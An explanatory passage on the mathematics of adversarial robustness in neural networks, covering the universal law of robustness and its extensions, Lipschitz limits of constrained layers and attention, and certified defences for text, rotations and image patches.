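The next table gives √(nd/p) for the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column uses 15 dimensions because the images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

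| Parameters | 784 dimensions | 15 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 3.9 |
| 200,000 | 15 | 2.1 |
| 3 million | 4.0 | 0.55 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.14 |

The law's lower bound on L adds no information when it is below about 1. Random inputs of length 1 are about 1.4 apart, so fitting opposite labels already requires an L of about 1.4. Under the law, a network therefore needs about nd parameters for the smoothest possible fit, although n parameters can be enough for a rough one.

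Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law can't be improved much. A sum of bumps, one on each training input, can fit every label with L of order 1. Each bump has height 1 or −1, according to the label, and is narrow enough to reach zero before the next input. Storing the centres and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. But this function is useless as a classifier, because a new random input is about 1.4 from every centre and scores zero. Having enough parameters therefore makes a smooth fit possible but doesn't ensure that it is accurate on new inputs.

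### What the law implies for real networks

Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with Madry and colleagues' robust training experiments on handwritten digits. In those experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. By the formula, a robust network needs roughly nd parameters, which is about 1 to 10 million if the effective dimension d is between 15 and 150. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke guessed that the effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, and concluded that good robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The largest LipNeXt network has 2 billion.

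They call this comparison highly speculative, and the result depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. They cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would give only 560 million parameters, a size that robustly trained networks had already reached in 2021. They add that a dataset confined to a small region can behave as if its dimension were larger. The experiments also measured accuracy on new images under attacks in the maximum norm, while the law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm.

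The constant in the law matters too. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives an explicit lower bound of

(ε/512) · √(nd/(cQ)),

where Q is at least 3.87p. If c and ε are both 1 and the network has as many parameters as examples, this bound exceeds 1 only when d is above about a million. For 784 dimensions it is 0.03. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, so the true requirement may be much higher. As proved, the law establishes how L has to grow with n, d and p, but it doesn't force any particular image classifier to be rough.

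Peter's extensions weaken the law's other assumptions to cover inputs that concentrate less tightly than Gaussian ones, mixtures of very different groups, networks with several outputs, and examples that depend on one another the way successive states of a random process do. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (2024) extends the law beyond squared error to a family of losses that includes common classification losses.

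Bubeck and Sellke found that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law of robustness. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had earlier conjectured that two-layer networks can't, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. Each neuron in such a network puts a kink in the function along a flat surface. Kinks on different surfaces can't cancel everywhere, and a function with Lipschitz constant L can't change slope by more than 2L at a kink, so a small L limits every kink however large the weights are.

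The main dispute is about isoperimetry. Without assuming it, Wu and colleagues prove only that L is at least of order ε · √(n/p), which lacks the factor √d. They suggest that about n parameters may be enough on real data, and mention that networks with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. But a weaker lower bound doesn't show that smaller networks suffice. The CIFAR-10 example also fits the original law, since nd is a million if d is an effective dimension of 20.

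Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on L that holds for any number of parameters. If n points fill a d-dimensional region, neighbouring points are roughly n^(−1/d) apart, so fitting their noisy labels requires an L of order n^(1/d). On a line, L has to grow in proportion to n, but in 40 dimensions the bound reaches 10 only with about 10^40 examples, so it matters only when the data have very few dimensions.

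von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, proved a version for decisions instead of scores, which rescaling can't affect. Under mild conditions, if a classifier fits its training labels better than the best achievable error rate, its average distance to the decision boundary is at most of order √(p/(nd)) for p ≥ n. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances, as measured by attacks, and higher accuracy on new images. This is consistent with the theorem, but making a network wider changes more than its number of parameters.

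A large network is not necessarily as smooth as the law permits. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) studies networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the output weights are trained. For common activations such as tanh, the sensitivity at a new input grows at least like the sixth root of n, however many neurons the network has. The proof requires n to be small compared with d^1.5. In a related model that approximates training the first layer instead, activations with the same value at t and −t reduce the sensitivity to the order the law permits. *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (2022), a replication study, supports the law but concludes that full robustness may require better architectures as well as larger ones.

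Smoothness on the training data doesn't guarantee robustness on new data either. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that an attack of size ρ can change a prediction by at most Lρ. If the root-mean-square training error is 0.2 and Lρ is 0.3, the average squared error on attacked training inputs is at most 0.25. But if the labels were assigned by coin toss, the average squared error on new inputs is at least 1, even without an attack.

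The law applies only to networks that fit noise, so one way to avoid it is to stop training when the training error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke report that earlier experiments found early stopping effective for robust training.

### Functions that constrained layers cannot compute

The law limits networks with too few parameters, but some 1-Lipschitz designs have a limitation that more parameters can't fix. In the maximum norm, a linear layer can't amplify a change if the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron add up to at most 1. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, found that ReLU networks built from such layers can't compute even the absolute value of a number. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) extended the result to other activations that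 act on each neuron separately, and to simple logical functions.

One such function decides whether any pixel in an image is on. In the maximum norm, a blank image and an image with a single pixel at full brightness are 1 apart, so a classifier could have a radius of 0.5 at both. The score max(x) − 0.5 achieves this with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

A network of constrained layers can't get close to a certified radius of 0.5. If we switch on the pixels of a blank image one at a time, the absolute changes in any first-layer neuron add up to at most 1, because its absolute weights do. The activation can't enlarge these changes, and each neuron in the next layer combines its inputs with absolute weights that also total at most 1, so the sum stays at or below 1 through to the final score. With d pixels, at least one must therefore change the score by no more than 1/d. One of the two images, before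 or after that change, has a certified radius of at most 1/(2d), which is about 0.0006 for 784 pixels.

An ordinary ReLU network with larger weights can compute the maximum exactly. Its true Lipschitz constant is then 1, but the product bound on that constant is much larger.

MaxMin layers solve the problem because they sort pairs of numbers, which gives the maximum of each pair without amplifying any change. Ten layers of pairwise comparisons can find the maximum of 784 pixels. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues proved that networks with sorting activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function in the maximum norm, and Murari and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Both results cover only functions with a single output, so the question remains open for networks that output one score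 per class.

### Errors close to most inputs

Isoperimetry also limits robustness directly, without any assumption about the number of parameters. Let μ be the probability that a classifier is wrong at a random input, and let m be the average distance from an input to the nearest error. This distance is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input, so it is close to m for almost all inputs. At the errors themselves it is zero, so errors can't be more common than isoperimetry allows for a deviation of m. This gives

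m ≤ √(2c · ln(2/μ)/d).

If c is 1, d is 500 and the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, the average distance to an error is at most 0.15, while two random inputs are about 1.4 apart. To double the bound to 0.3, the error rate would have to fall to about one in a billion. Making the scores smoother doesn't raise the bound unless it also reduces the error rate.

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues studied a task of this kind, telling apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A trained network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a search along the spheres found points it misclassified. A classifier can get every point right by comparing its distance from the centre with a threshold between 1 and 1.3, so the limit applies only to imperfect classifiers.

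In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues proved a related theorem for images, treated as points in a cube with brightness from 0 to 1. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The share of that class's images that are either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of a different answer is at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. If U is 1 and ε is 0.5, the share is at least 85%, whatever the dimension.

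Natural images are far from evenly spread over the cube, since almost every point in it looks like static. In 3,072 dimensions, a cube 93% as wide fills only about 10^−97 of the original volume. A class confined to this smaller cube has a U of at least 10^97, so the theorem gives no information for ε below about 8.4. However, a large U doesn't show that a class is safe. Images spread evenly over the smaller cube would be almost as vulnerable as images spread evenly over the full one, because the same theorem applies after rescaling.

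The answer therefore depends on the shape of the set of natural images, which nobody knows exactly. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar and colleagues tried to estimate how concentrated the set is by searching digit and photograph datasets for small regions that lie close to many images. They concluded that concentration explains only part of the vulnerability of existing classifiers. They used finite samples and searched only simple shapes of region, so they could have missed a small region that lies close to even more images. The large distances between image classes are further evidence that better classifiers are possible.

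### Robustness to changes that matter

A classifier can also be too insensitive. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier with a maximum-norm radius above 0.5 at every image would therefore have to give every image the same answer.

Smaller changes can still turn one digit into another. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits to change which digit people saw, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. They altered some images with an automatic search and others by hand, then asked people to label them. People gave a new label to 88% of the hand-altered images when pixels could change by up to 0.4, and to 26% when the limit was 0.3.

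The same study examined a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. Where a certificate is valid, the network gives the altered image the same label as the original, so it is wrong whenever the alteration has changed the digit. Certified robust accuracy still counts this as a success because it measures correctness only on the original image. Tramèr and colleagues also found that training networks to be robust to larger changes made them more prone to this kind of error.

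A radius of 0.4 is larger than 0.37, which is half the distance between the closest digits of different classes. No single radius suits a whole dataset, because one that is reasonable for a clear 0 may be too large for a 4 that resembles a 9. To avoid rewarding excessive insensitivity, a tester has to choose a radius within which people agree that the class stays the same.

### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

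Most language models and many image classifiers use attention. An attention layer receives a list of vectors, one for each word fragment or image patch, and replaces each vector with a weighted average of all of them. The standard form computes the weights by taking dot products between the vectors and applying softmax, which makes the results positive and scales them to add up to 1. Luo and colleagues show that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of only ½. Attention's lack of smoothness comes from the dot products, because they multiply one part of the input by another.

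Suppose the list is 0, t and −t, and the layer uses the products unchanged. The output for the first number is the average of the list, which is 0. If the first number increases slightly, its product with t rises and its product with −t falls, so the average shifts toward t. The slope of the output with respect to the first number is (2t² + 1)/3, which is 1 when t is 1, 67 when t is 10 and 6,667 when t is 100. Since t can be arbitrarily large, the layer has no global Lipschitz constant.

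A finite constant exists if the inputs are bounded. Transformers, the networks built around attention, usually normalize their vectors, which limits their size. But Brau and colleagues point out that the standard normalization also amplifies changes without limit as the variation within a vector approaches zero. Designers have replaced dot products with distances or a scaled measure of the angle between vectors, and have replaced normalization with simple centring.

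*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) limits the weights during training and rescales the attention scores. A language model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted the next word fragment correctly 21% of the time. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of about 10^264, which is useless for certification. The bound combines the constants of many layers, so the true constant may be far smaller. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and say that Lipschitz constraints have so far been more useful for stabilizing transformer training than for certification.

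### Text, rotations and patches

Even a small Lipschitz constant would not by itself certify how a language model responds to changes in text. The constant limits the effect of small changes to the vectors that represent words, but replacing one word with another moves its vector by a fixed distance, which may be much larger than the certified radius.

A more natural measure is the edit distance, the number of characters someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora et al., 2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of convolutional text classifiers in this measure. On a collection of news articles, its method certified that 38.8% of the texts would still be classified correctly after any single edit, and 13.9% after any two. Each certificate takes one run of the network.

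Edit distance doesn't follow meaning closely either. Changing "the film was good" to "the film wasn't good" takes three edits and reverses its meaning, while "I loved it" and "what a wonderful film" are both praise but differ in most of their characters. A certificate that the classifier's output stays the same under many edits could therefore force it to misclassify one of the first two sentences, and still not cover the change between the last two.

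Images have the same problem. Suppose a black-and-white image 224 pixels high has a sharp vertical edge. Shifting the edge sideways by one pixel changes 224 values by 1, which is a Euclidean distance of about 15 and the largest possible change in the maximum norm. People would describe the picture the same way, but certified radii for ImageNet are at most about 3, too small to cover this shift. A ball large enough to include the shifted image would also include many images that belong to other classes.

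A tester can avoid this by measuring the change in other units, such as the angle by which a given photograph is rotated. The rotated image depends only on that angle, so the tester can work out how fast the margin changes with it and cover the whole range of angles with a modest number of tests. Adding scale and brightness makes three dimensions, which is still manageable. The resulting proof covers only those transformations of that photograph.

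For a patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, the number of altered pixels matters more than how much each pixel changes. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, have a network classify many narrow vertical strips of an image, then choose the class with the most votes. If the image has 224 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide, a patch 30 pixels wide can touch at most 49 of them. Changing 49 votes reduces the winner's lead by at most 98, so a larger lead proves that the patch can't change the answer, whatever its colours. This guarantee doesn't require the network's scores to be smooth.
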